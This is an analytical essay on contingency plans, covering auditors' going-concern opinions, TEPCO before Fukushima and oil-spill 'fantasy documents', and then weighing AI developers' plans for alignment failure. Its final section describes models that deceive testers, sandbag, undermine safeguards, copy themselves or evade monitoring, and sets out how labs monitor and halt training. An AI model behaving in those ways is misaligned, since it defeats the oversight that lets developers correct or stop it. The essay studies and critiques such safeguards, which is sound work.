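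It is hard to prove that auditors' going-concern opinions help cause bankruptcies rather than just predict them. *Financial regulation and bankruptcy prediction* reports that these opinions were associated with a 20–56% higher probability of bankruptcy among American companies from 1992 to 2018, even after allowing for analysts' forecasts. *Going concern modifications and the self-fulfilling prophecy* finds more bankruptcies among companies that received the opinion than among other distressed companies, and attributes the difference to the opinion. But auditors see confidential documents and meet the managers, so they may pick out the companies that were going to fail anyway. When Carey and colleagues made a similar comparison among Australian companies in 2008, they found no self-fulfilling effect.

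The accounting researcher Joseph Gerakos and several co-authors studied the problem in a 2016 working paper. Three of them returned to it in *Do Forecasts of Bankruptcy Cause Bankruptcy?*, a later study by Papakostas, Hahn and colleagues. The later study aimed to measure how much receiving the auditor's opinion changes each company's probability of going bankrupt. Nobody can observe the same company both with and without the opinion, so the researchers made different assumptions about how much auditors privately knew and calculated the effect each assumption implied, using more than 20,000 yearly observations of listed American companies.

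| Assumed private knowledge of auditors | Spread (standard deviation) | Average rise in bankruptcy risk | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 0.1 | 10.0 percentage points | 7.1 to 12.9 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 4.1 | 2.7 to 5.6 |
| A lot | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| A lot, leaning towards bad news | 1.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

The more auditors know that the public does not, the fewer of the extra bankruptcies the opinion itself caused. The data cannot show how much auditors know, so the estimate of the opinion's effect runs from 0.3 to 10 percentage points. For the video-rental chain Blockbuster, one assumption implies that the opinion it received in 2009 raised its risk of bankruptcy from 2.9% to 10.7%, and another implies a rise from 4.0% to 6.3%.

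Papakostas and colleagues are reasonably confident that the effect exists. However, their model assumes that an opinion never makes bankruptcy less likely. This excludes cases where the opinion alarms managers, who then cut spending and save the company, which is how an early warning is supposed to help.

The effect was larger where creditors had more power. Under the moderate assumption, the opinion raised the risk by about 12 percentage points for roughly the most indebted tenth of observations, and by about 3 points for the rest. Even so, most companies that receive the warning don't enter bankruptcy within a year. Of the 2,921 companies in *Are Going Concern Issues Disclosed in Audit Reports Associated* that received their first going-concern opinion between 1999 and 2015, 16.8% did.

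A contingency plan should usually be less alarming than an auditor's warning, which predicts trouble within twelve months and offers no remedy. A company can write a plan in a good year and use it to show lenders how they would get their money back. Once the company is visibly struggling, though, people may take a new plan as a sign that the end is near. Waiting until a plan is needed therefore means publishing it at the most dangerous time.

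### A plan that becomes evidence: TEPCO before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. Nearly all the safety equipment stopped working, and three reactors melted down. In 2002 the station's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had completed a set of contingency measures for severe accidents, to be used after the normal safety systems had failed. These included vents to relieve pressure around a reactor and cables to share power between reactors, but TEPCO stopped adding to them after 2002.

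Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the first independent inquiry in its history, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (2012), which finished about six months after its members took office. Critics dismissed TEPCO's own first report as self-justification. The company then formed a task force, which drew on the parliamentary inquiry and several others to examine why TEPCO had been so badly prepared.

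In October 2012 the task force was unusually frank about the reasons for TEPCO's lack of severe-accident measures. One was concern about "litigation risks" if the company admitted that such measures were necessary (TEPCO, 2012). New measures might also have alarmed people living near its plants and encouraged the anti-nuclear movement. The task force also cited a "latent fear" that the reactors would have to shut down until the measures were ready.

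TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) explains why power companies worried about the legal consequences of accepting that reactors needed more protection against severe accidents. Plaintiffs had sued to cancel the permit for Shikoku Electric's Ikata nuclear station, and accepting this would make it very difficult for the companies to argue in such cases that existing reactors were safe enough. Their industry federation, which included TEPCO, strongly opposed the government's idea of making severe-accident measures compulsory.

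Fear of this kind also affected what TEPCO learned. In 1999 a flood knocked out power at Le Blayais, a French nuclear station. TEPCO's staff studied why the flood walls had collapsed but not how easily a flood could cut off all power. One reason was fear that TEPCO might lose a permit or face a long shutdown if they acknowledged that an event could exceed the design standards. The 2013 plan describes people who had "stopped thinking" because they believed that announcing new risks would lead to excessive demands. Schoemaker and Tetlock's taboo scenarios work in much the same way, but people at TEPCO had first kept quiet partly to protect its permits and avoid lawsuits.

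During the accident, workers pumped in water from fire engines and used temporary batteries to restore gauges and valves. American regulators had required very similar measures after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and TEPCO thought having them already in place might have slowed the accident. Its managers had also never ordered preparations for several reactors failing at once.

Legal fear explains at most part of this. TEPCO's staff missed the American measures when they visited American plants, and they overlooked published reports that mentioned them. The 2013 plan identifies the root cause as a belief that a severe accident was so unlikely that further improvements were hardly necessary. It also lists cost, overwork and a lack of technical skill as causes, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

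TEPCO had something to gain from showing remorse, because it wanted permission to restart other reactors. But the admission was also against its legal interest, which makes it more believable. UPI quoted a plaintiff in a shareholder lawsuit against TEPCO executives as saying the company had "changed its position 180 degrees". A spokesman said TEPCO had neither accepted nor denied liability.

That lawsuit also shows that silence protects a company only temporarily. If TEPCO had admitted in 2005 that it needed more measures, its opponents could have used the admission in court immediately. By saying nothing, it risked much larger claims, but only if there was an accident. Managers who think an accident is almost impossible will prefer silence.

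### A worked example

Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of failing in a way that would cost it 20 and the public 80 (in millions or billions). A contingency plan would halve the public's loss but leave the firm's unchanged. The firm has to disclose the plan, which makes lenders and customers nervous enough to raise the chance of failure to 13%. The three-percentage-point rise is invented, but it falls within the range that Papakostas and colleagues estimated for going-concern opinions.

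| | No plan | Published plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 10% | 13% |
| Firm's loss if it fails | 20 | 20 |
| Public's loss if it fails | 80 | 40 |
| Firm's expected loss | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Public's expected loss | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| Total expected loss | 10.0 | 7.8 |

The plan reduces the total expected loss by more than a fifth but leaves the firm 0.6 worse off. A board that looks only at the firm's interests will rationally reject it, even though this harms everyone else.

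This result depends on four assumptions:

- **Disclosure raises the chance of failure.** If the chance stayed at 10%, the firm would have nothing to lose. If it rose above about 16.7%, the total expected loss would exceed 10, and publishing the plan would do more harm than good.
- **The firm bears little of the damage.** If it had to pay for more than about 21% of the public's loss, it would be better off with the plan.
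- **The plan does not help the firm.** If it also cut the firm's own loss by more than about 23%, from 20 to below 15.4, the firm would publish it willingly.
- **The plan works.** At a 13% chance of failure, it has to reduce the public's loss by at least 29% to be worth publishing. A useless plan would only add to the danger.

Suppose instead that the firm fears lawsuits. Disclosure leaves the chance of failure at 10%, but after a failure, members of the public use the plan to win 6 in damages. The firm's expected loss is again 2.6, so it is just as reluctant to disclose. But the 6 goes to the victims, and the total expected loss falls to 6. Fear of creditors can be a good reason for society to tolerate some secrecy, because a panic destroys value, but fear of paying compensation is a much weaker reason.

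For a frontier AI developer, the second assumption probably holds more strongly than in the example. A company can lose no more than it is worth, while the harm from a catastrophic failure of alignment could be far greater. Its executives and staff would suffer too, but so would those at every other company, and this does little to change what each company gains by keeping quiet. The first assumption is less certain. AI companies warn of serious risks in their securities filings, so investors may already know that alignment could fail, in which case they would learn little from a plan.

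### What a secret plan solves and what it costs

The obvious response is for the firm to write the plan and keep it secret. In the example, this gives the best outcome. The chance of failure stays at 10%, the public's loss still halves, and the total expected loss falls to 6. The plan won't frighten lenders as long as it stays secret, and Blunt's election preparations show that secrecy can last.

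But the firm's own expected loss is still 2, the same as with no plan. If writing the plan costs anything, or if there is any chance of a leak, the firm does better without one. Secrecy makes the plan less dangerous to the firm but gives it no new reason to write one. Secrecy is also poor protection in court, because in countries such as the United States a plaintiff can often force a company to hand over internal documents.

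A plan becomes harder to keep secret as it improves, because the people who would carry it out have to practise it, including suppliers and officials outside the organisation. If each person who knows about the plan has a 1% chance of letting it slip, the chance that it gets out is about 10% with ten people and about 63% with a hundred. A serious rehearsal might easily involve a hundred people, so an organisation that wants to keep its plan secret has a reason to leave it mostly untested.

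Sir Jeremy Heywood, head of the UK's civil service, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that officials had held an away day before the 2016 EU referendum to discuss what they would face after a Leave vote. The prime minister did not know about it. Heywood said this was not contingency planning because "there was no plan". The discussion may have helped those who attended, but officials could not settle who would decide what, or secure money and staff, without the prime minister's approval.

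When the accident happened, people outside TEPCO did not know their part. The company had coordinated too little beforehand with the regulator and the prime minister's office, and its chain of command was unclear. Orders from headquarters and the prime minister's office then added to the confusion. TEPCO also admitted that its training had been a formality and that criticism after exercises had not led to the necessary improvements. Exercises do little good if nobody acts on the results, and outsiders cannot press a company to act on exercises they never hear about.

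Outside reviewers also find gaps that planners have missed or prefer to ignore. The House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee found "weak contingency planning" in the government's preparations for the border after Brexit, according to PoliticsHome's *Government post-Brexit border planning reckless, say MPs*. The committee found no workable alternative if a new customs computer system was not ready in time. In a later report covered by The New World, it said that the sensitivity of the negotiations was no excuse for withholding information about preparations from Parliament and the public.

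If the secret plan in the example went untested and cut the public's loss by a quarter instead of a half, the total expected loss would be 8. That is slightly more than the 7.8 from a published plan that works, even though publishing the plan makes failure more likely. Some of the benefit may also depend on the public knowing what to do. For example, people who live near a nuclear plant need to know about an evacuation plan to practise it.

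Secrecy creates a further problem when the plan contains a promise to stop. If the condition for stopping is secret, the company can change it as the danger approaches, and nobody outside will know that it existed. A rival deciding whether to slow down also cannot take the promise into account.

A company can announce that a plan exists, what would trigger it and who would decide, while showing the sensitive details only to a supervisor. In 2016, for example, the Treasury and the Bank of England disclosed that they were preparing for market turmoil. *Contingency preparations for exiting the EU with no deal*, a report by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, later described how the government was organising Operation Yellowhammer. It was meant to help Parliament examine those preparations, which were already publicly known. Regulators of large banks also see more of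 a resolution plan than the public does.

The Seoul commitments similarly allow an AI developer to share details of its plan with its government that it withholds from the public. This avoids frightening investors while still letting someone outside the company judge the plan. But the arrangement works only if somebody in government has the expertise to test the plan and the authority to reject it.

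## Disaster plans written to reassure

In 1987 Alaska's Department of Environmental Conservation, which had the power to reject a bad plan, approved one in which a group of oil companies promised to clean up large spills in Prince William Sound. Two years later the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there, and the companies could not do most of what they had promised.

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, went to Alaska that summer to study the response. He had been working on plans for nuclear war. In the public library at Valdez, the port where the Alaskan oil pipeline ends, he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke recalls later telling a former oil worker in an Anchorage bar that the industry's plans "read like fantasy documents". He kept the term for disaster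 plans that reassure people but could not work.

### How an organisation comes to write one

Clarke's *Mission Improbable* (1999) describes an organisation that needs other people's consent to do something dangerous, such as run a nuclear reactor or fill a tanker. Regulators, courts or neighbours first want to know that it could cope with a disaster. The organisation has little or no experience of one, and often nobody else does either. An honest planner would have to say that nobody knows how well the response would work, and regulators would probably not license a reactor on that basis.

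So the planners look for a similar event that they know how to handle. An electricity company repairs its lines after storms every year, and an oil company mops up small spills in harbours. The planners treat the disaster as a larger version of the familiar event and apply the same methods. Guillén (2001), who reviewed the book for *Administrative Science Quarterly*, considers this argument its main contribution. The comparison turns uncertainty, where nobody can say how likely or how bad the event would be, into a risk that experts can estimate and officials can call acceptable.

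The US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war is a strong example of a disaster plan written to reassure. It set out who would replace dead managers and what transport would be available. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills.

Such a plan wins approval because it shows reviewers that somebody is in control. As Guillén stresses, Clarke traces these plans to conflicts among companies, regulators, local governments, courts and protesters, so no single powerful group has to arrange them. Clarke also thinks that the people who make the promises may well believe them.

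### The *Exxon Valdez*

Alyeska, a consortium of seven oil companies, ran the Alaskan pipeline and was mainly responsible for the first response to a spill. Clarke (1989), in *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill*, examined Alyeska's 248-page plan. Maps and lists of equipment filled perhaps two-thirds of it. Alyeska also worked through two imaginary spills, one of 4,000 barrels and one of 200,000 barrels (8.4 million gallons). It included the larger spill only because the state insisted, and gave it two pages of detail.

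Alyeska thought the most likely tanker spill during the terminal's 30-year life was 1,000 barrels, and called a spill of 200,000 barrels, the largest in its plan, "highly unlikely". In 1986 it had told the state to expect one that large about once in 241 years. But at that rate, the chance of at least one over 30 years is about 12%, which is not negligible.

Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the *Exxon Valdez* struck a well-known reef and lost about 260,000 barrels.

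| | Alyeska's 200,000-barrel scenario | What happened in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Winds of 5 knots, seas under 5 feet | Mostly calm for nearly three days, then winds of 70 miles per hour |
| Booms (floating barriers) and skimmers at the ship | Within 2.5 to 5 hours | After about 14 hours |
| Cooperation among agencies | No difficulties | Confusion over who was in charge |
| Oil recovered | 65% (50% at sea, 15% from the shore) | About 14% |
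| Oil evaporated | 15% | About 20% |

The 1989 oil figures come from *Fate of the oil spilled from the Exxon Valdez*, which also estimates that about half the oil broke down biologically on beaches or in the water. The 14% figure includes oil that crews collected long after the first response had failed.

Clarke criticised Alyeska for assuming nearly ideal conditions. The weather was good for almost three days, as Alyeska had assumed, but the response still failed. By the time a storm arrived, crews had recovered, dispersed or burned about 1.5% of the oil. They lacked the supplies and equipment they needed. Alyeska had about 4,000 gallons of dispersant, a chemical that breaks up oil slicks, and needed nearly 500,000. Its response barge was damaged and empty on the night of the spill. Snow had buried some of the gear, and only one of the workers present could operate both the forklift and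 the crane needed to move and load it.

At least five contingency plans covered the area, some written by federal and state agencies. According to the National Response Team's *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill* (1989), a federal report to the president, the plans did not refer to one another or establish a workable chain of command. An official told Clarke it was like a pilot losing an engine and radioing the airline's chief executive to ask what to do.

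Clarke thinks greed explains only part of this. Boats and boom cost money, but the state had approved the plan, and the Coast Guard had reduced its own ability to track ships near Valdez. After twelve years without a catastrophe, all of them filtered out bad news and gave weight to good news, a habit he calls the disqualification heuristic. State officials also had few ways to penalize Alyeska short of stopping the oil, which supplied 85% of the state's budget.

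Alyeska denied that the reviews had been a formality. Polasek (1989), its vice-president for operations, told a state commission that the approvals "were not idle exercises". He said Alyeska had informed every reviewer that even a 4,000-barrel spill in ideal conditions would put oil on the shore. He was defending a company in serious legal trouble, but the plan supports him on this point. Alyeska expected 1,600 of the 4,000 barrels to reach the shore. The unrealistic part was its claim that crews would recover 1,500 of those 1,600 barrels.

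### The Shoreham evacuation plan

Clarke also studied the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, near New York City, with the sociologist Charles Perrow. The Long Island Lighting Company needed an evacuation plan before it could run the station at full power. The county government decided that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to take part, so the company wrote a plan that relied on its own employees.

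Electricity companies send crews out after every big storm, so they have good reason to think they can manage an emergency. Guillén describes how they base their plans for nuclear accidents on methods that have worked in natural disasters. But evacuating hundreds of thousands of people from a crowded island takes a long time even if everyone cooperates, and emergency workers may leave their posts to look after their own families. Crews repairing power lines after a storm seldom face that choice, because the worst danger to their homes has usually passed.

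Nobody had to carry out the plan because the station never entered commercial service, so Shoreham is weaker evidence than the *Exxon Valdez* that such a plan must fail. But the county remained unconvinced, which shows that a plan may not reassure everyone it is meant for.

### BP in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig started an oil leak that BP could not stop for months. The company had two response plans, a 582-page plan for the whole Gulf and a 52-page plan for the rig's site. The federal government had approved both the year before.

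The Associated Press checked BP's spill plans and found mistakes, including those described in CBS News' *BP's Spill Contingency Plans Vastly Inadequate*. BP listed Peter Lutz, a sea turtle expert who had died in 2005, as someone to call in a spill. It gave wrong telephone numbers for several other specialists, and named walruses, sea otters and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none of them live there. PEER, a group that represents public employees, suggests in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP’s Oil Spill Response Plan?* that BP had copied the animals from a plan for the Arctic.

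Other errors mattered more than the walruses, because correct wildlife and telephone lists would not have stopped the oil. BP claimed that the combined response could remove 20 million gallons of oil a day, about as much as leaked in the first six weeks. It expected no significant harm to the coast, because the well was 48 miles out and it assumed the response would be effective. It also put the chance of oil reaching Louisiana within a month at 21%. A sheen arrived after nine days, but this is weak evidence that the estimate was wrong, because an event with a 21% chance happens about one time in five. The most serious gap, which PEER found, was that the plan never discussed how to stop a deepwater blowout, even though it spent nearly 600 pages on spills in the Gulf, where BP had many deepwater operations.

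BP replied that its spill response was the largest in history and that many parts of it had worked well. The Interior Department, whose agency had approved the plans, left the questions to later investigations.

Clarke suspected that BP had made the same mistake as Alyeska. Planners in Alaska had applied assumptions from small spills in sheltered water, where a clean-up can succeed, to an enormous spill with little change. He thought BP had probably assumed that shallow-water methods would work a mile down, but admitted that he did not yet have the details to prove it.

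### Signs of a plan that cannot work

These cases suggest four things to look for before a disaster. Each corresponds roughly to one part of the five-part test.

| Sign | How it appeared | Part of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Planners have borrowed the method from an easier problem | Alyeska scaled up a small spill; the owners of Shoreham drew on experience with storms | Action |
| Planners have listed resources but not set them aside | Alyeska counted the same boom for several uses | Resources |
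| Nobody has tested the assumptions | BP claimed to be able to remove 20 million gallons a day | Rehearsal |
| The plan suits the people who approve it better than the people who would use it | Alaska's plans did not establish who commanded whom | Authority |

A plan can have an entry for every part of the five-part test and still be a fantasy document. Alyeska had a long list of equipment, but in December 1977 a state official checked the list for the Valdez terminal against what was there and found 137 of 170 items broken or missing. Earlier that year, he had complained that Alyeska had assigned the same 11,000 feet of boom to three jobs. The question about resources therefore has to include whether they exist, whether they work, and whether they will be needed elsewhere at the same time.

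Alyeska also rehearsed. In a November 1986 drill that used floating oranges in place of oil, a state official judged its performance barely acceptable. Alyeska had prepared extensively for the drill and had refused to interrupt tanker traffic for it. A drill like this can show whether people can follow the plan under conditions that suit them, but not whether the plan would recover 130,000 barrels of oil. TEPCO's training before Fukushima was a similar formality.

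None of the signs in the table concerns a plan's trigger, because a grounded tanker or a burning rig is hard to miss. The trigger may be the hardest part to get right when a failure develops slowly, and these cases offer little guidance on it.

A lack of close experience does not alone make a plan useless, since any plan for a disaster that has never happened has this problem. Clarke gives the example of nuclear plant operators, who train in simulators for accidents they have never seen. It is a worse sign when planners have no experience, do nothing to make up for it, and still promise a precise result. Clarke also expected a realistic scenario to include some failures, but Alyeska's assumed that the weather would be ideal, the radios would work and a dozen agencies would perform perfectly, all on the same day.

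### Hindsight

One objection to Clarke is that a failed plan will always look foolish, even though the people who approved it could not have known which disaster was coming. The objection is partly fair, because his best-known cases are disasters, as are Schoemaker and Tetlock's. According to Grist (2010), Clarke calls most corporate contingency plans fantasy documents. If the label fits most plans, it does little to help a reader choose between them.

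In Alaska, though, people had identified the problem years before the spill. Dan Lawn, who inspected the terminal for the state, wrote in 1982 that the recovery rates in the plan were 80% too high. In 1984 Jim Woodle, Alyeska's own marine superintendent at Valdez, wrote to the company's president that there was "serious doubt" that it could clean up even a medium-sized spill. Alyeska dismissed him within hours of receiving the letter, which gave his colleagues a strong reason to keep quiet about their own concerns.

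Past spills also provided a standard for judging Alyeska's plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil in the Ocean*, which left the *Exxon Valdez* out of the cases it examined, reports that crews have rarely recovered more than 10 to 15% of the oil from a large spill. Alyeska's 65% was at least four times what experience elsewhere would have suggested. A reviewer could have applied the remedy for the planning fallacy by asking why Alaska would do so much better.

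For the Gulf, Clarke points to a 1979 blowout that released oil for nearly ten months. The blowout preventer, the device meant to seal the well, failed then too. He concedes that the true worst case is always beyond imagination, but thinks planners can go well beyond assuming that everything will be all right. A reviewer could have caught BP's smaller errors at the time, for example by telephoning Lutz's university and learning that he was dead.

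### Whether a symbolic plan is better than none

A plan that could not work as written may still help. Writing it brings together people who would otherwise meet for the first time in the emergency and makes managers think about the danger at least once. Clarke accepts that parts of the Alaskan plans were fine models of preparation. On the night of the spill, the state official who boarded the tanker knew to call Alyeska, as the plans prescribed.

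But the contacts were mostly among the organisations that had written and approved the plans. In its scenario for a small spill, Alyeska had promised to put boom around the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay within six hours. Local fishermen had been offering their boats since the first morning. Clarke reports that no major organisation put boom there for several days, and that the fishermen pooled their money, bought boom from as far away as Japan and Europe, and saved the bay.

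Research on organisational façades gives a better argument for symbolic plans. A façade is a front that people put up to convince investors, regulators and others that they are running an organisation properly. In *What Lies Behind Organizational Facades and How Organizational Façade Lie*, Abrahamson and Beaumard (2008) describe a small US research company, which they call Sogenious Labs, that belonged to a French industrial group. When headquarters ordered it to bring its research into line with the market, the engineers spent two weeks making slides that mixed old projects with new ones and unfinished work with finished work. The visiting executives were delighted, and afterwards everyone went back to their old projects. The group's Chinese subsidiary then copied the new structure from the slides, and it worked there.

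Abrahamson and Beaumard conclude that a façade can protect useful work from pointless rules, and that others can sometimes turn it into something real. The Chinese staff succeeded partly because they had no old projects to protect. They also had time to try another structure if the new one failed, whereas a company may not get a real chance to correct its disaster plan until the disaster is under way. Something similar happened in Alaska, but only after the spill. According to *How Alaskans reimagined oil spill prevention and response*, published by PWSRCAC, a citizens' council for the Sound, the governor gave Alyeska 38 days to set up a system that could handle another *Exxon Valdez*.

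A symbolic plan may also do harm. If managers believe they can clean up any spill, they have less reason to pay for preventing one. Guillén criticises Clarke for being inconsistent about this. In parts of the book the plans seem to have no effect on daily work, but towards the end Clarke says they make organisations less watchful and less likely to learn. Guillén suspects the second view is right but wanted better evidence. The Alaskan record supports that view but doesn't settle the question. In the early 1980s Alyeska gave up its full-time spill team and assigned the work to employees with other jobs. Clarke attributes this to growing confidence in the system, but Alyeska was also cutting costs.

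Clarke wants organisations to keep planning but to admit what they cannot control. In Alaska, an honest planner might have written that crews would recover perhaps a tenth of a large spill, that much of the rest would reach the shore, and that the available boom would go to the salmon hatcheries first. Alyeska could have carried out that plan, but it would have had to ask Alaskans to accept tankers on those terms. Clarke found that Alaskans had never seriously debated the risk of tanker spills in public.

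## What AI developers say they will do if alignment fails

In March 2023, Anthropic admitted in its Core Views on AI Safety that nobody knew how hard alignment would be, which came close to the honesty Clarke wanted from the oil companies. It described three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques or modest improvements are enough. In the intermediate one, alignment takes a large scientific effort that might succeed. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system much more capable than themselves, so nobody should build one.

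Other developers have written more about procedure and less about that last possibility. Some promised to stop work on a model that became too dangerous, but several have since weakened that promise.

### Anthropic's pessimistic scenario

Anthropic said that if the pessimistic scenario proved true, it would gather evidence that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a slightly less bleak scenario, AI progress would halt while researchers kept working on safety. Anthropic expected the signs to be sudden and hard to spot, so it said it should act as if it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it was not.

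This is a thin contingency plan. The trigger is a judgement about the state of a science, but Anthropic did not say what result would settle it or who would make it. The main action is to persuade other people, so it works only if they listen. Anthropic also did not say what would happen to its own models, customers and staff.

The starting assumption is the most useful part because, like a numerical trigger, it shifts the burden of proof. But it matters only if it changes decisions. Anthropic could act on it by refusing to train a model, or by funding more safety research, which it already wanted to do.

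By 2025, Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer to run its safety policy, according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025). It referred high-risk cases to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. In the 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic also promised to rehearse for emergencies, including a pause in training. It has since dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

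### OpenAI's halt at the Critical level

The plainest instruction to stop is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability in its models and sets two thresholds for each. At the High threshold, it needs adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At the Critical threshold it needs them during development too, and until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, the instruction is to "halt further development". A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can do one of the following:

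- help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help;
- find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of cyberattack when given only a general goal;
- improve AI by itself, either as a research agent better than any human scientist or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

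These thresholds measure what a model can do, not whether OpenAI's alignment methods work, and a model could deceive its testers well before it reached any of them. OpenAI puts the abilities closest to an alignment failure in a separate group that it is still researching. These include undermining safeguards, deliberately doing badly in tests, and surviving and copying itself without permission. OpenAI's planned responses to the first two do not include a halt. If a model may be hiding its abilities, OpenAI would find a better way to test them or assume a cautious upper limit on them. If a model undermines safeguards, OpenAI would require evidence that the safeguards could withstand this.

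The self-improvement threshold may also come late. It is met only after the faster pace has lasted "several months", and OpenAI's example of that pace is a new generation of models in four weeks. If several months means three, about three generations could appear before OpenAI met its condition for stopping. OpenAI could stop sooner if it judged that it had built a superhuman research scientist, but people can argue about that for a long time.

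OpenAI also writes the standard that safeguards must meet before the halt can end. It first rated a model Critical on 1 September 2026, when it concluded that Astra had reached the cybersecurity threshold (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). It released Astra later that week with stronger safeguards. This is consistent with the framework, which requires OpenAI to "halt further development" only until the safeguards are good enough.

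A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, deals more directly with alignment. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* alongside it. The new framework sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers, which it calls exploratory except for the risks of self-improvement. A model in the top tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably show whether it is evading human control.

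That definition is hard to use as a trigger because it describes a model that the company's monitors can't catch. OpenAI would have to infer the danger from tests of how well the model can hide. The company says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, and doing the same here would partly solve the problem.

If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. It also has a plan for assessing the severity of safety incidents, containing them and finding their cause. These measures are useful, but they assume that there is a fix. OpenAI does not describe what it would do if its researchers looked for years and found none.

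### Who can overrule a halt at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership, which also answers for its revenue, can accept or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision and can intervene. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) made the committee independent of management, under the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and gave it authority to delay a release.

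The reviewers who graded developers for the Future of Life Institute in 2026 want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the advisers. One argument for keeping that power is that somebody has to be accountable for the final decision and advisers can be wrong. But leaders who overrule a warning face the same pressures that led managers in other industries to discount bad news. The power would be less worrying if OpenAI had to publish each use of it.

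When OpenAI restructured, the Attorneys General of the states involved also secured commitments from it about safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), which tracks OpenAI's compliance with those commitments, describes these decisions as the one narrow area where the nonprofit parent kept total control. In principle, the nonprofit could therefore order a halt against investors' wishes.

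### What OpenAI added from August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the framework dated from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were now approaching or reaching thresholds that had once been hypothetical. The announcement followed a security breach by one of OpenAI's unreleased models. OpenAI does not seem to have finished the rewrite. The announcements on its *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November do not include a new version, so the 2025 text still stands, with newer rules for training added alongside it.

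OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) contains the most precise of these plans. Automated monitors watch training and tests in which capable models use tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Unless the teams can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

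This rule does well on the five-part test. It has a numerical trigger, an action and named teams. If the evidence is still unclear when the time runs out, the activity stops by default, so nobody has to persuade others to stop it. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is a sign that the company has committed resources. But the rule is incident response, because it covers only stopping one activity after one alarm, and a company could follow it perfectly for years while its general approach to alignment failed.

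OpenAI goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. It now thinks developers should have to produce safety-case documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to operate. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already rely on them. OpenAI admits that its own documents cannot yet match the rigour of those industries, and it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

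A report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case. It covers alignment, the isolation of the model from other systems, and monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to reply.
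3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If a new problem undermines the safety case, OpenAI starts a plan for pausing all related runs.

Like a premortem, the dissent report makes it someone's job to find faults. Performance reviews also hold a run's leaders accountable for its safety case.

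The veto is a larger change. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the advisers have to persuade the leadership to stop, whereas under the new guidelines any senior reviewer can stop a run by withholding consent. However, the reviewers all work for OpenAI, which was still introducing the procedure when it published the guidelines.

By November OpenAI could also stop a model quickly. On the 9th it announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. On the 18th it described its safeguards at each stage from research to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It can stop a model's output during research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Alyeska never had equipment that ready. But speed matters most when the danger is sudden. If doubts about alignment build up over two years, getting someone to give the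 order will be harder than carrying it out.

It is less clear who does the work these rules require. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### How the promise to stop faded at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, said that if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other measures such as more precise testing. Even the strongest version of this commitment therefore did not require a halt. The company had also not yet decided which safeguards each dangerous ability would require. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* pointed out that the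 company might decide this only after a model had crossed the threshold.

Under a later version of Google DeepMind's policy, the response to a warning "may involve" putting work on hold. The current version contains no commitment to do so. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute concluded that the company had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments.

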